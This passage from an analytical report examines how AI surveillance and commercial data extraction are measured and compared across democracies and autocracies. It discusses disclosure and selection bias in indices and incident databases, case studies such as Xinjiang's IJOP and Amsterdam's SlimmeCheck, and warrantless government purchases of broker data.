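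A government can also have a surveillance system without using it. The data page for the 2022 edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (Feldstein, 2022), describes the 97 governments first as having "acquired" the tools and then as "actively using" them. Yet Feldstein's essay describes a smart city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years. It also reports that after 8,000 cameras were installed in Lahore, Pakistan, crime in the province rose or stayed flat. The index leaves out airport border gates and cameras in shopping malls and other private spaces.

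The two editions also classify regimes differently. For 2019, Feldstein averaged ratings from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem and set his own cut-offs, while for 2022 he used V-Dem's classes directly. A change in the share of "closed autocracies" with AI surveillance could therefore result from the change in classification alone.

Feldstein reports a strong relationship between cuts to political liberties and later abuse of surveillance technology, so regime type seems to predict misuse of the technology better than it predicts ownership.

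The 2022 edition, now more than four years old, is the last one on the index's data page. A narrower inventory of spyware and phone-cracking tools, which Feldstein and Brian Kot published in 2023, covers part of its subject. They found that 74 governments had bought such tools from commercial firms since 2011, and that 44 of these were autocracies. Autocracies are therefore a majority of the known buyers of spyware but a minority of the governments known to have AI surveillance, so the comparison depends on which technology an analyst counts.

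### What governments disclose themselves

Autocracies can publish extensive records of what they buy. China's procurement law requires public bodies to publish tenders and contract awards, partly so that the central government can curb corruption among local officials. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched almost 3 million contracts from a Chinese Ministry of Finance database to records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest.

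They found that local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases worked, they looked at how weather affects the likelihood of protests. The effect was weaker in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, which suggests that the technology suppresses protest. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both the state and commercial customers.

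This evidence is more specific than anything in Feldstein's index because it covers when, where and after what events officials bought the systems. It comes from the government's own paperwork, so a defender of Beijing can't easily dismiss it as hostile reporting. ChinaFile, an American online magazine, used the same kind of source in 2020 when it analysed about 76,000 surveillance-related notices.

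Procurement data also has gaps. China's procurement law exempts purchases that involve state secrets, so the most sensitive systems are probably missing. A contract does not show whether the police switched the system on. The unrest records come from an automated collection of news reports, so they omit protests that censors kept out of the news. If officials also bought cameras after those protests, the estimate understates the link between unrest and purchases.

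The same four economists studied international sales of facial recognition in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, and they bought more of it in years of unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. However, Feldstein notes that European and American vendors have sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these tools reached an entity in Xinjiang.

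American records are harder to assemble in one respect, because thousands of local police forces buy their own equipment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the University of Nevada, Reno, compile them in the Atlas of Surveillance, which covered more than 3,000 forces when it launched in 2020. Students and volunteers did much of the work, openly and without needing permission. An organised Chinese group that tried to map China's police technology would face serious risk.

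Some governments publish lists of their own AI systems, but only 6 of 36 OECD countries have an open register of the algorithms they use, according to the OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government*.

Publishing an inventory of AI systems gives critics evidence to use against the government. The 2024 inventory of American federal AI listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which could affect people's rights or safety. Vota (2026), in *What is Your Government's Responsible AI Achievements*, points out that 206 of the 227 had received extra time because agencies could not certify that the required safeguards were in place, and calls this a 91% non-compliance rate. The term "non-compliance" goes too far, since the rules allowed extensions, but the criticism is fair. China publishes no figures from which to calculate a rate for its ministries. A table with 91% for the United States and a blank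 for China would mislead many readers about which government is more careful.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases record cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, such as a wrongful arrest or a fake video used for fraud. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public, which editors check and group by event. By Stanford HAI's count, it gained 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024. Adams and colleagues cite a rise of 46%. The difference may arise because editors keep adding older cases, which raises the earlier year's total.

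The OECD's monitor instead uses software to find news articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards. Zeng and colleagues report that its count rose by about 4,000 in 2024, or 104%, which implies nearly 8,000 incidents that year. That is more than 30 times the other database's figure for 2024. Both numbers depend on what the databases' makers count as an incident and on which events someone wrote about, so neither is an estimate of how much harm AI did in the world.

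Zeng and colleagues calculate that the United States accounted for 31% of recorded incidents in 2023 and 27% in 2024. The country produces about a quarter of the world's economic output and is home to many of the largest AI companies, so this share is not obviously inflated. Language probably distorts the records more. The OECD built its monitor on a news service that processes English-language articles, and most reports in the AI Incident Database are also in English. Neither is likely to record a harmful welfare algorithm in Vietnam unless someone reports on it in English.

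Zeng and colleagues turn such counts into points in the AGILE Index. They combine four databases, including the two above, and for each country take the number of incidents and the ratio of incidents to GDP. The basic formula for putting a figure on a 0-to-100 scale is:

Exposure = 25 × (country's figure − average) ÷ standard deviation + 50

(Their annex calls the divisor the variance, but the formula only makes sense with the standard deviation.) They repeat the scaling where scores bunch together, average the two results, and subtract that average from 100, so more incidents mean a lower score.

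Suppose AI does the same amount of harm in Arden and Belmar, the two invented countries, and their economies are the same size. Belmar's newspapers report 40 incidents and Arden's censored ones report 4. The sample's average and standard deviation are both 20. Belmar's exposure is 75, so it scores 25 points, while Arden's is 30, so it scores 70. Dividing by GDP doesn't close this gap. The dimension makes up an eighth of the AGILE total, so Arden gains more than five points overall from its censorship.

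Zeng and colleagues find that poorer countries tend to have lower "AI risk exposure" and treat this as one of their advantages. Some of the difference may be real, since a country that uses little AI will have few accidents with it. But poorer countries also have fewer technology reporters, fewer lawyers who bring such cases, and less coverage in English, and the index can't distinguish a low number of incidents from a lack of reporting. The team explains the indicator by saying that more incidents make governance more urgent, which is a reasonable use of the data, but more reported incidents don't necessarily mean that a country has a worse environment for governing AI.

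### How openness makes a country look worse

Disclosure bias is the error that makes open countries look worse because more of their failures are on record. A government's misuse of AI reaches an international dataset only after someone outside the agency learns about it, from a leak, a lawsuit or a person it harmed, and is able to publish it. A researcher then has to find and understand the publication, and a reviewer has to accept it as credible.

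If Arden's government misuses AI in five ways, and each has a 50% chance of becoming known outside the agency, then a 50% chance of reaching print, then an 80% chance of being found by a researcher, each has a 20% chance of entering the dataset. On average, one will. If Belmar's government misuses AI in two ways, each with a 90% chance of entering the dataset, on average 1.8 will. Belmar would average nearly twice as many entries as Arden, despite having less than half as much misuse.

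The Global Index on Responsible AI applied a misuse penalty to 35 of 135 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The size of each penalty depends on how many of the seven types of misuse the researchers recorded between November 2023 and September 2025.

| Types of misuse on record | Countries |
|---|---|
| Four | China, Netherlands |
| Three | Belarus, Israel |
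| Two | Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| One | Australia, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Canada, Chile, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, Mexico, Montenegro, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Uganda, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay |

V-Dem classifies nearly two thirds of these countries as democracies, although slightly fewer than half of the world's countries are democracies. The pattern is stronger for civil society engagement with AI. Of the 15 countries that score highest on this measure, 12 are on the list, compared with only four of the roughly 40 that score below 5 out of 100 (Myanmar, Saudi Arabia, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates).

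Disclosure bias is not the only possible explanation. Countries with active civil society groups are often richer and use more AI, and groups may form because a government is misusing it. The Gulf monarchies help separate these explanations because they are rich and use a lot of technology but have little independent civil society. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have one recorded type each, and Bahrain, Oman and Qatar have none, while the Netherlands alone has four. It seems unlikely that the Dutch government misuses AI in more ways than all six Gulf governments combined.

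The Netherlands' strong Open Government Act, public register of algorithms, and courts that rule against ministries help explain why outsiders know about the misuse there, but they don't excuse it. This kind of bias also doesn't always favour closed states. China has as many recorded types as any country, probably largely because so many foreign journalists and scholars investigate it. A small dictatorship that few outsiders study may look much better than a large one.

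Adams and colleagues acknowledge that cases may go unreported where civil society is weak, and that more transparent countries may suffer from "detection bias". They add that the diversity of the 35 countries shows that collecting such evidence is feasible. It does show that researchers can find some cases in closed countries, but not that they find the same share of cases everywhere, which a fair comparison would require.

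Absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. Feldstein wrote in 2022 that surveillance practices in India, Nigeria and Singapore already raised concerns about privacy, fairness or the rule of law, but only India is among the 35. Hungary is missing too, although its March 2025 law on facial recognition at banned gatherings falls within the period covered. The researchers may have had good reasons for these omissions. For example, Feldstein's findings cover a different period, and a law that permits a practice does not prove that the police used it. But a reader who sees only a score without a penalty can't tell which reason applied, or whether the researchers checked the country.

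### Which cases get studied at all

Selection bias arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out, even if every fact about the chosen cases is correct. Adams and colleagues recorded two types of misuse in Ukraine, for example, but their 135 countries do not include Russia, Iran or Turkey. The team chose countries where it had institutional partners and could recruit suitable researchers, which also excluded Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Nobody left Russia out to protect it, but anyone who uses the list to compare the two sides of the war will find misuse only in Ukraine.

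The political scientist Barbara Geddes described a common form of the error in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who wanted to explain fast economic growth in poor countries had studied successes such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments had repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at a much wider set of developing countries and found almost no relationship, because many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions too. The earlier scholars missed these countries because they had chosen their cases by the outcome they wanted to explain.

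Research on AI is open to the same mistake. Suppose an analyst collects ten notorious surveillance scandals and finds that private contractors built the software in eight of them. Contractors may be dangerous, or they may just build most government software, including the systems that never caused a scandal. To tell the difference, the analyst also needs to examine systems that worked acceptably. The six-system study by Sania and colleagues has a similar limit.

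Choosing cases by outcome has legitimate uses. One well-documented scandal is enough to show that an abuse can happen in a democracy, and studying it closely can show how officials got around the safeguards. But it can't show how common such abuses are, or whether they are more common in autocracies.

Language also affects which cases scholars study. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, including American sentencing software, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, on qualities such as legitimacy and accountability. Rost considered including China but did not, because the author could not read the Chinese regulations needed for a fair assessment. Excluding China and explaining why was better than guessing, or than leaving it out without giving a reason, as many studies do.

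The omission still affects what the study can show. Rost found that legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system, which seemed to depend more on how well an institution was designed. China would have been a useful test, since its regulators can order a company to change a product quickly but give the public little chance to contest the order. Rost also required each case to have enough primary documents for a structured evaluation, which is sensible but favours cases from open governments even when language is no obstacle.

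If most scholars who publish in English make the same reasonable choice, there will be much more research on how Western institutions fail than on how Chinese ones work. The few studies of China will then tend to be about its most notorious systems, because those are the ones with English sources.

### Remedies

Local researchers can find court rulings, tenders and local news that a foreign team would miss. Adeleke and colleagues relied on them for the Global Index on Responsible AI, but the questionnaires, guidance and correspondence with reviewers were all in English, which limits who can take part. A local researcher in a closed country may also have to consider the consequences of documenting police misconduct. The index's report names its contributors but not the country each one covered, while V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret. Secrecy is safer for the researchers but makes it harder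 for outsiders to judge whether they were independent. Pairing a local researcher with someone from the diaspora, who can submit the sensitive findings, may be the best compromise.

**Adjusting for press freedom.** If an analyst knew that 20% of misuse in Arden reached the record and 90% in Belmar, dividing each count by its rate would give the true numbers, 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for Arden and 1.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2 for Belmar. Nobody knows these rates. If Arden's rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, its true number could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10. A count of zero stays zero whatever the rate, so the method fails for the most secretive countries. Using a press freedom score to guess the rates would also make any comparison of regime types circular. The adjustment helps show how far a conclusion depends on reporting, but it is a poor basis for ranking countries.

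Statisticians who study wars have a better method for estimating what is missing. They compare two independent lists. Suppose procurement notices show facial recognition in 40 Chinese cities, news reports show it in 30, and 12 cities are on both lists. The notices include 12 of the 30 cities in the news, or 40%. If they include 40% of all cities with facial recognition, the total is about 100, and the two lists together include 58 of them.

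The method assumes that the lists are independent. If reporters find stories by reading procurement notices, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Peru's truth commission used a version of the method in 2003 and estimated about 69,000 deaths and disappearances in the country's internal conflict, compared with about 24,000 on record. A 2019 reanalysis put the total closer to 48,000. Although the two estimates disagree, they are more informative than treating the recorded number as complete.

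A dataset should have at least four categories for each type of misuse: documented, searched for without result, not searched for, and shown to be absent. Showing absence requires positive evidence, such as an independent audit or an enforced ban. The Global Index penalizes neither Norway nor Turkmenistan, but finding nothing is much stronger evidence of absence in Norway, where journalists and auditors can investigate, than in Turkmenistan. Schwab and colleagues already distinguish unsuccessful searches from searches not done when they record AI rules. Doing the same for misuse would take little extra work, because researchers know which searches they carried out.

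**Matched searches in several languages.** The analyst searches the same kinds of source for every country, such as tenders, court decisions, newspapers and rights groups' reports, and spends about the same time on each. People who know each system have to draw up the search terms, because literal translation is not enough. Chinese tenders often use the names of government programmes, such as "Sharp Eyes", a scheme to extend video surveillance in the countryside, while an American police force may call a similar facility a "real-time crime center".

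The analyst can then test the search on cases already known from other evidence. If it finds 18 of 20 known systems in the United States but only 7 of 20 in China, a lower Chinese count is not evidence of better conduct. The test probably overstates how complete the search is in both countries, because known systems are easier to find than secret ones. The analyst should run the test before comparing the totals and publish the results beside them, since an analyst who has already seen which country looks worse will be tempted to stop searching when the answer seems right.

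## State surveillance and commercial data extraction compared

Studying a few AI systems closely covers far fewer cases than counting them in every country, but it can reveal whether their safeguards worked. Sania and colleagues studied six systems in six countries and concluded that the features that enable authoritarian practices did not divide clearly by regime type, although they had expected these features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies.

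| System | What it does | Problems on record |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | A private company's cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits fail |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Police compare passing faces with a watchlist | Officers largely decide for themselves what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for fraud checks | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
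| Lavender, Israel | Recommends people in Gaza as military targets | A 10% error rate, and checks that reportedly took 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), Xinjiang | Combines police, medical, utility and location data to flag people | Targets Uyghurs and relies on arbitrary signs of criminality |
| Sfera, Moscow | Recognises faces on the metro, where passengers can pay by face | Police detained 141 people over protests by 2022 |

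Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, development, links to other systems, testing, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They searched the same categories of source for all six, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations. They then matched the features they found to six traits of authoritarian practice:

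- Coercive capacity means that the executive has more power to use or threaten force.
- Accountability erosion means that oversight weakens or disappears.
- Symbolic safeguards are checks that exist but that nobody meaningfully enforces.
- Information control includes invasive monitoring as well as the manipulation of news.
- Anticipatory repression means intimidating or punishing people before they act.
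- Boundary control means singling out a group, often a minority, for worse treatment.

| Trait | Flock | UK vans | SlimmeCheck | Lavender | IJOP | Sfera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability erosion | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Symbolic safeguards | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Information control | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipatory repression | | | | | Yes | Yes |
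| Boundary control | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each system has at least one trait, so the finding that enabling features occur in every type of regime holds for these six. But the traits vary with regime type more than Sania and colleagues acknowledge, since information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems.

The definitions also favour closed states, because safeguards must exist before they can be symbolic, and oversight must exist before it can erode. The Xinjiang platform therefore has no mark for either trait, while a British police van has one for accountability erosion. Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight and safeguards for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems, so some marks may be absent only because evidence was lacking.

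One entry may fail the reversal test. Sania and colleagues classify data pooling as information control in Xinjiang, but only as coercive capacity for Flock, whose network lets police search license plate records from other cities. The Xinjiang platform also draws on medical and electricity records, which may justify the difference, but they do not state this as a rule.

SlimmeCheck was the only system that officials formally dismantled, after a series of bias audits. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the city corrected the bias against migrants and tried the software on real applications, but the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Sania and colleagues conclude that clear test criteria make it easier for officials to give up a system. This is plausible, but SlimmeCheck was also a small pilot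 that the city had built itself, with no vendor involved and no security crisis prompting it, and a single case can't show which of these facts mattered.

A more serious limit is that the study covers only features that enable authoritarian practices and leaves features that counteract those practices to later work. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, both ended their Flock contracts in 2025 after residents objected to the cameras. This was a weak check, since Flock kept growing nationally, but people in Xinjiang have no such check. A grid that omits these events will make the United States and Xinjiang look more alike than they are.

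Sania and colleagues also considered only systems with enough documentation in English, but this did not always make the closed country harder to study. They found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's cameras, partly because Human Rights Watch had reverse-engineered the app that Xinjiang police use.

### The same questions for police and companies

The six-system study was not designed to compare how much harm the systems do, and only one of them, Flock, belongs to a private company. Comparing state surveillance (the collection and analysis of data on people by or for public authorities) with commercial data extraction (the same activity by companies for profit) requires questions that apply equally to both.

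| | Xinjiang's IJOP | US border and immigration agencies | WeChat | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects? | Police | App makers and brokers, who sell to the agencies | Tencent | The companies |
| How much? | Detailed files on a region's people | Bulk phone locations, among other data | Messages, contacts and payments | Searches, posts, browsing and location |
| For what purpose? | Finding people to investigate or detain | Border and immigration enforcement | Services, advertising and required censorship | Mostly advertising |
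| What can happen to the person? | Detention without trial | Arrest and deportation | Loss of the account, or a police visit | Manipulation, exclusion, exposure |
| Can they leave? | No | Only partly | At a high cost | With effort |
| Do the data reach the state? | Always | By purchase | On demand, without a judge | On legal demand, or through brokers |
| What remedy exists? | None that is independent | Courts and Congress, if people find out | Regulators and courts, but only against the company | Regulators, courts and juries |

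Commercial data extraction affects far more people than state surveillance does. About 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day. Much commercial tracking happens through real-time bidding, the automatic auction of advertising space. When someone opens an app with an empty ad slot, an exchange sends details about the phone, often including its location, to many possible advertisers, and those that lose the auction can keep the details. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that these auctions expose the average American's data 747 times a day and the average European's 376 times.

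European privacy law evidently reduces this trade but does not end it. In November 2025, the German news site netzpolitik.org and its partners reported that brokers had given them samples with 278 million location records from phones in Belgium. Some of the phones belonged to people who worked for EU institutions.

The Xinjiang police know much more about each person. According to Human Rights Watch, their app prompted officers to record people's height and blood type, and the platform flagged those who used too much electricity or avoided the front door. The consequences are also far more severe. In a Chinese police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, officials reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. They sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and criminally detained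 another 706.

An advertising company can exclude people from offers, show them manipulative messages, or leak information that ends a job or a marriage. These harms can be serious, but a company cannot imprison anyone without persuading a government to do it.

### Leaving

Few people can avoid either kind of collection completely. Advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence concluded that few Americans can keep their information out of the data on sale, according to EPIC's *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*. Refusing to share data may also achieve little, because a person's friends upload their contact lists and neighbours install cameras.

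Laws can make it easier for people to opt out of companies' use of their data. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and the EU gives users of the largest platforms a similar choice. The United States has no such federal rule, so Chinese app users have a right in this narrow area that most Americans lack.

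People can't use any of these rights against the police. A Uyghur in Kashgar can't opt out of the IJOP, and a Londoner can avoid a facial recognition van only by taking another street. People in China can leave WeChat, but for many that means giving up their usual way to pay, talk to their children's school and reach colleagues.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In the early 2000s the US government set aside $8 million for Matrix, a search system that helped state and local police with investigations. It withdrew the money by 2005 because of public concern about privacy. The data company LexisNexis bought the technology for more than $700 million. Despite the opposition to Matrix, the government now pays to use a private database and is one of LexisNexis's biggest customers.

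The market has since grown to cover phones. Brokers gather information from apps and web browsers for advertisers, and they also sell bulk location data to police departments and federal agencies, according to *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (Joffe-Block, 2026). *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document showing that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tracked people's precise movements over time with advertising data of the kind that often comes from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought similar tools that can follow the phones in a whole neighbourhood, and about 70 members of Congress asked for an investigation.

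Insurance claims, medical bills and airline passenger records are for sale along with location data, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. Cushing (2026), in *locate x*, describes a leaked list of ICE's tools that includes phone locations and facial recognition apps.

The FBI buys commercial data without a warrant and won't rule out buying location data. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, its director, Kash Patel, confirmed that the bureau buys "commercially available information". The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had confirmed buying Americans' location data, but the FBI said that neither he nor the bureau had mentioned location data in that answer, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. However, when Senator Ron Wyden asked Patel to commit to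 not buying location data, he refused, as TechSpot reported. Analysts should read a vague answer from a Chinese police minister just as carefully, without treating a refusal to rule something out as confirmation.

*Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling that police generally need a warrant to get location history from a phone company, did not address purchases from brokers. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares these purchases to police without a warrant paying a landlord for a spare key. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases as fair game. His argument is strongest for data that is open to anyone, such as a public social media post. It is weaker for location records, because most people do not know that their phone's movements are for sale, and because police, unlike advertisers who buy the same records, can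 arrest people.

Disclosure is improving slowly. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on how the intelligence agencies acquire commercial data, with some figures on spending and use. Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal law enforcement does not have to publish anything similar. The public therefore still learns of purchases by ICE and the FBI mostly through leaks, records requests and hearings.

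Language models could make purchased data much more useful by searching and combining records far faster than teams of analysts could. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the lawyer Faiza Patel (2026) argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. This is a warning about capability, not evidence that the Pentagon has used the models that way.

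### When a company has to help

Chinese law gives companies little choice about cooperating with the state. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support, and the 2015 counterterrorism law extends this duty to decryption. The Data Security Law requires strict approval before the police obtain data, but the approval comes from within the state, and no independent judge reviews it.

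There is less evidence about how often the police use these powers. Google and Meta regularly publish the number of government demands for user data they receive, but Tencent and Alibaba do not. Most known cases come from leaks, foreign firms and people the police contacted. After the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, for example, some participants told reporters that police had traced them through their phones' locations. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool that would track "high-risk" Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the tool.

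China's national online identity service, which formally started in July 2025, shows why an analyst should assess data collection by companies and by the state separately. The service is voluntary and lets users prove who they are to an app without giving the company their name or identity number. Companies learn less about these users, but the public security ministry, which helps run the service, may learn more about which apps they use.

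Democracies also force companies to help with surveillance. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their exchanges with Americans. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. The law expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let the collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Congress is still arguing over whether to require a warrant.

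In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep the whole case secret. The British power resembles China's, but Apple could contest the order and newspapers could report it.

European institutions have applied the same test to the United States and China. Companies may send Europeans' data to another country only if the protection there is "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European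 data accessible to its staff in China had equivalent protection there.

The United States responded to the 2020 ruling by creating a review court for foreigners' complaints, and the EU's General Court accepted the new arrangement in September 2025. The EU applied the same rule to both countries, so the different results are not a double standard. However, the EU doesn't apply this transfer test to its own members' intelligence services, because it lacks the legal competence to do so and not because anyone has shown that they behave better.

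### What social credit does and does not do

China's social credit system, which the government planned in 2014, is a loose collection of databases and blacklists, and most of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes, meet safety standards and honour contracts. Many Western descriptions refer to a single score that the state gives every citizen based on their behaviour, but no such national score exists. Vincent Brussee of the Berlin think tank MERICS and Jeremy Daum of Yale have both documented how much the popular picture differs from the rules.

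The part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not complied with a judgment, usually by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, and their names are public. The Financial Times counted 8.54 million of them in December 2023. Some cities also ran schemes that gave residents points for volunteering and deducted them for offences. In 2019, an official of the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores for rewards but not to restrict people's basic rights.

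Private scores add to the confusion. Sesame Credit, from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, rates users from 350 to 950, and the score can get them perks such as deposit-free rentals. It is a commercial product, more like a loyalty scheme combined with an American credit score than a police file.

Other countries have similar penalties. The United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and many states have suspended driving licences over unpaid court fines. An analyst who objects to all travel bans for debtors should object to them in both countries. The Chinese list is worse because it involves public shaming on a large scale and the Communist Party directs the courts. The journalist Liu Hu, who had written about official corruption, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after a defamation case.

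The social credit system is a real instrument of control that can be used against critics, but calling it AI mass surveillance is misleading, since it consists mostly of ordinary records and lists. Sania and colleagues give it as an example of AI mass surveillance, citing a 2018 article. The surveillance used to send people to camps runs through police platforms like the IJOP, which writers who focus on the imaginary score tend to overlook.

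### Remedies against companies and against the state

Guo Bing's case against the wildlife park is one of many that companies have lost over personal data. In September 2025, a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from users who had turned a tracking setting off. In the same month, the French regulator fined Google €325 million, partly over advertising cookies. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations (Bode, Cushing and Masnick, 2026, *location data*). In 2022, China's regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for offences that included collecting 107 million passengers' face records.

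Where a person lives matters much more for their protection against the state than against companies, as it did for Robert Williams in Detroit and the bank customers in Zhengzhou. In Mississippi, a magistrate judge rejected four FBI requests for "tower dumps", the records of every phone that connected to a mobile mast during a given period, and a more senior judge upheld the decision (Cushing 2026, *3rd party doctrine*). The Chinese protesters whom the police traced through their phones had no comparable judge to turn to.

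But the Mississippi judges could rule only because the FBI had asked for warrants. An agency that buys location data doesn't need a warrant, and the people in the dataset rarely find out. Some American remedies against companies also preserve the government's access to data. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission restricted sales of sensitive location data by the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which supplied government customers, but made limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

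Legislatures can close this gap. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own police. A similar federal bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but never became law.

### Three views of corporate and state power

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, made the best-known case against commercial data extraction in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that firms such as Google treat human experience as free raw material. They collect more data than their services need, use the surplus to predict behaviour, and sell the predictions to advertisers. They also have a reason to shape what people do, because that makes the predictions more reliable.

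Zuboff distinguishes commercial data extraction from totalitarianism. In her account, totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted people's loyalty, while the companies steer behaviour from a distance and don't care what anyone believes. But she thinks both take away people's ability to govern themselves.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, whether or not they ever do. This definition covers private masters as well as governments, and it would cover a company that can change what billions of people see without answering to them.

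Zuboff's case is weakest on how much companies can shape behaviour. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote, and researchers estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes, about one for every 180 people. That could decide a close election, but it is far from controlling anyone. Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that the companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to sell advertising, and that their real power comes from monopoly. If he is right, users may still be dominated in Pettit's sense, because they have nowhere else to go, but increasing competition would help them more than limiting how companies predict their behaviour.

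Others hold that state power differs in kind, because only a state can lawfully imprison, deport or kill, and because people cannot switch to a competitor. American constitutional law reflects this view, since the Fourth Amendment binds governments and not companies. The Xinjiang figures are strong evidence for it. But the comparison is unfair if it sets the worst states against ordinary companies. Amsterdam's welfare software, SlimmeCheck, was also a state system, and a broker that sells the locations of people who visited an abortion clinic may do more harm than it did.

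According to the third view, state surveillance and commercial data extraction can't be separated because data pass so easily from companies to governments. Neil Richards argued in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that government and private surveillance support each other, so the law should deal with them together. Quintin argues in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) that the surveillance industry and its data will be an "irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces" as long as they exist. *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* cites Zuboff's similar worry that surveillance capitalism is turning into a surveillance state. Companies also support surveillance by foreign governments. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies including IBM and Dell had helped to build China's police surveillance systems.

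Purchases by CBP and ICE support the third view, but how the data reach the state still matters. American companies can stop selling data. In November 2025, the American airlines' clearing house announced that it would stop selling passenger records to federal agencies after lawmakers objected. Tencent could not publicly refuse the Chinese police and expect to stay in business. An American legislature can also prohibit the sales without restricting the companies' other activities. The separation between company and state is weak in both countries, but American law permits these sales, whereas Chinese law requires companies to cooperate.

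The second and third views are compatible. If state power is uniquely dangerous, even someone who doesn't mind advertising has more reason to worry about commercial data collection, because some of that data reaches the state.

### What Beijing and Washington say about each other

In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), China's foreign ministry accused the United States of indiscriminate surveillance of rivals and allies, including the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time.

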